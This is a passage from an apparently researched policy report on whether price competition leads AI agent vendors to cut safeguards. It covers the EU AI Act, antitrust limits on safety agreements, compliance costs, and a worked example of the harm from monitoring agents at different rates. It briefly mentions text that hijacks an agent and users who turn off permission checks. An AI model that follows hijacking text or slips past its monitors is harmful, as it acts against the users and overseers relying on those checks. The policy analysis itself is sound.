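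SB 53 can still make some cuts to safeguards harder to hide. A large developer faces penalties if it doesn't follow its published framework, and it must publish and justify any major change to that framework. But these rules protect only the safeguards the framework includes. The Illinois audits could add an outside check, though not until 2028.

The EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing credit, come closer to setting a minimum standard for agent safeguards. Providers must build in record-keeping and human oversight, and deployers must assign competent people to supervise the system. Of the laws in the table, only these rules directly address businesses that let their own staff skim agents' work.

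An agent that fixes tax code or answers routine complaints normally falls outside these rules. But a recruitment firm that repurposes a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants takes on a provider's duties (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The firm could then owe far more under the law than it paid for the agent.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards for complying with them weren't ready. By October, standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Because of the delay, the high-risk rules will take effect more than a year after the 2026 price cuts. The transparency rules already apply, and they address the lack of AI disclosure that the AI Agent Index found.

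### Agreements among rivals

Vendors that fear a rival will undercut them by dropping safeguards could all agree to keep them. In the United States, such an agreement risks breaking the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn price fixing outright and weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, gives the example of developers agreeing to pause work on a dangerous model. The pause might prevent a disaster, but a court could treat it as an illegal agreement to restrict output.

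AI developers already cooperate to some extent. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes information-sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI also evaluated each other's models in 2025. They used only publicly released models, and Felstead suggests this may be because they feared regulators.

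His proposals would reduce that fear in several ways:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already gives joint research some protection, so that it also covers temporary limits on output that address a specific safety risk.
- It could exempt the sharing of AI safety information from competition law, as a 2015 law does for information about cyber threats.
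- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
- Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before they carry it out.

Felstead is concerned with catastrophic risks from frontier models. The case for letting agent vendors agree on everyday safeguards is weaker. Suppose they all agree to have a person check one task in 50, which adds an average of 2 cents to the cost of each task. That is a large increase on a 6-cent task, and no member of the agreement could undercut it by checking fewer tasks. The agreement would also shut out a vendor with a cheaper and better automated check. A safety defence would probably fail in court, as the engineering society's did.

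An agreement could even lower protection. In Tsoy's model, competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit, so firms that set their safety levels together to maximise that profit would invest less.

It is safer for vendors to share the attacks they find than to agree on how much to spend on safeguards. If one vendor finds text that hijacks its agent and sends that text to its rivals, each can fix the flaw in its own way and set its own price. Earlier evidence on software suggests that companies patch a flaw faster when other companies' products have it too. A regulator or an open standards body, rather than the vendors, can set any common minimum for safeguards.

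### The case against intervening

Some vendors are improving their safeguards without a legal minimum. For example, Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for auto mode's classifier. Legal rules would add costs even where protection is already good. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mostly gave the EU more time.

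Fixed compliance costs burden small vendors most. The European Commission estimates that the rules for certain high-risk systems add between €23,850 and €40,400 per system, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. The higher figure comes to 0.2 cents per task when spread over 20 million tasks, but 40 cents per task when spread over 100,000. A rule meant to stop price competition from weakening safeguards could therefore leave the market to a few large companies.

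Higher prices could also push users towards agents with no protection. In the earlier monitoring example, 640 harmful tasks per million got through when the vendor checked 40 percent of tasks, and 100 got through when it checked them all. With an unmonitored agent, all 1,000 would get through. A law that made vendors check every task instead of 40 percent would reduce harm unless more than 60 percent of the work moved to unmonitored agents. But if vendors were already checking 90 percent of tasks, the law would prevent at most 90 harmful tasks per million, and it would increase harm if more than 10 percent of the work moved.

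Users can easily avoid a required safeguard. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already run with permission checks off, and a business can run an open-weight model on its own computers without buying from a regulated vendor. How many users would do so depends on what the safeguard costs. They have little reason to avoid a cheap classifier, but regular human review could make a 6-cent task much more expensive.
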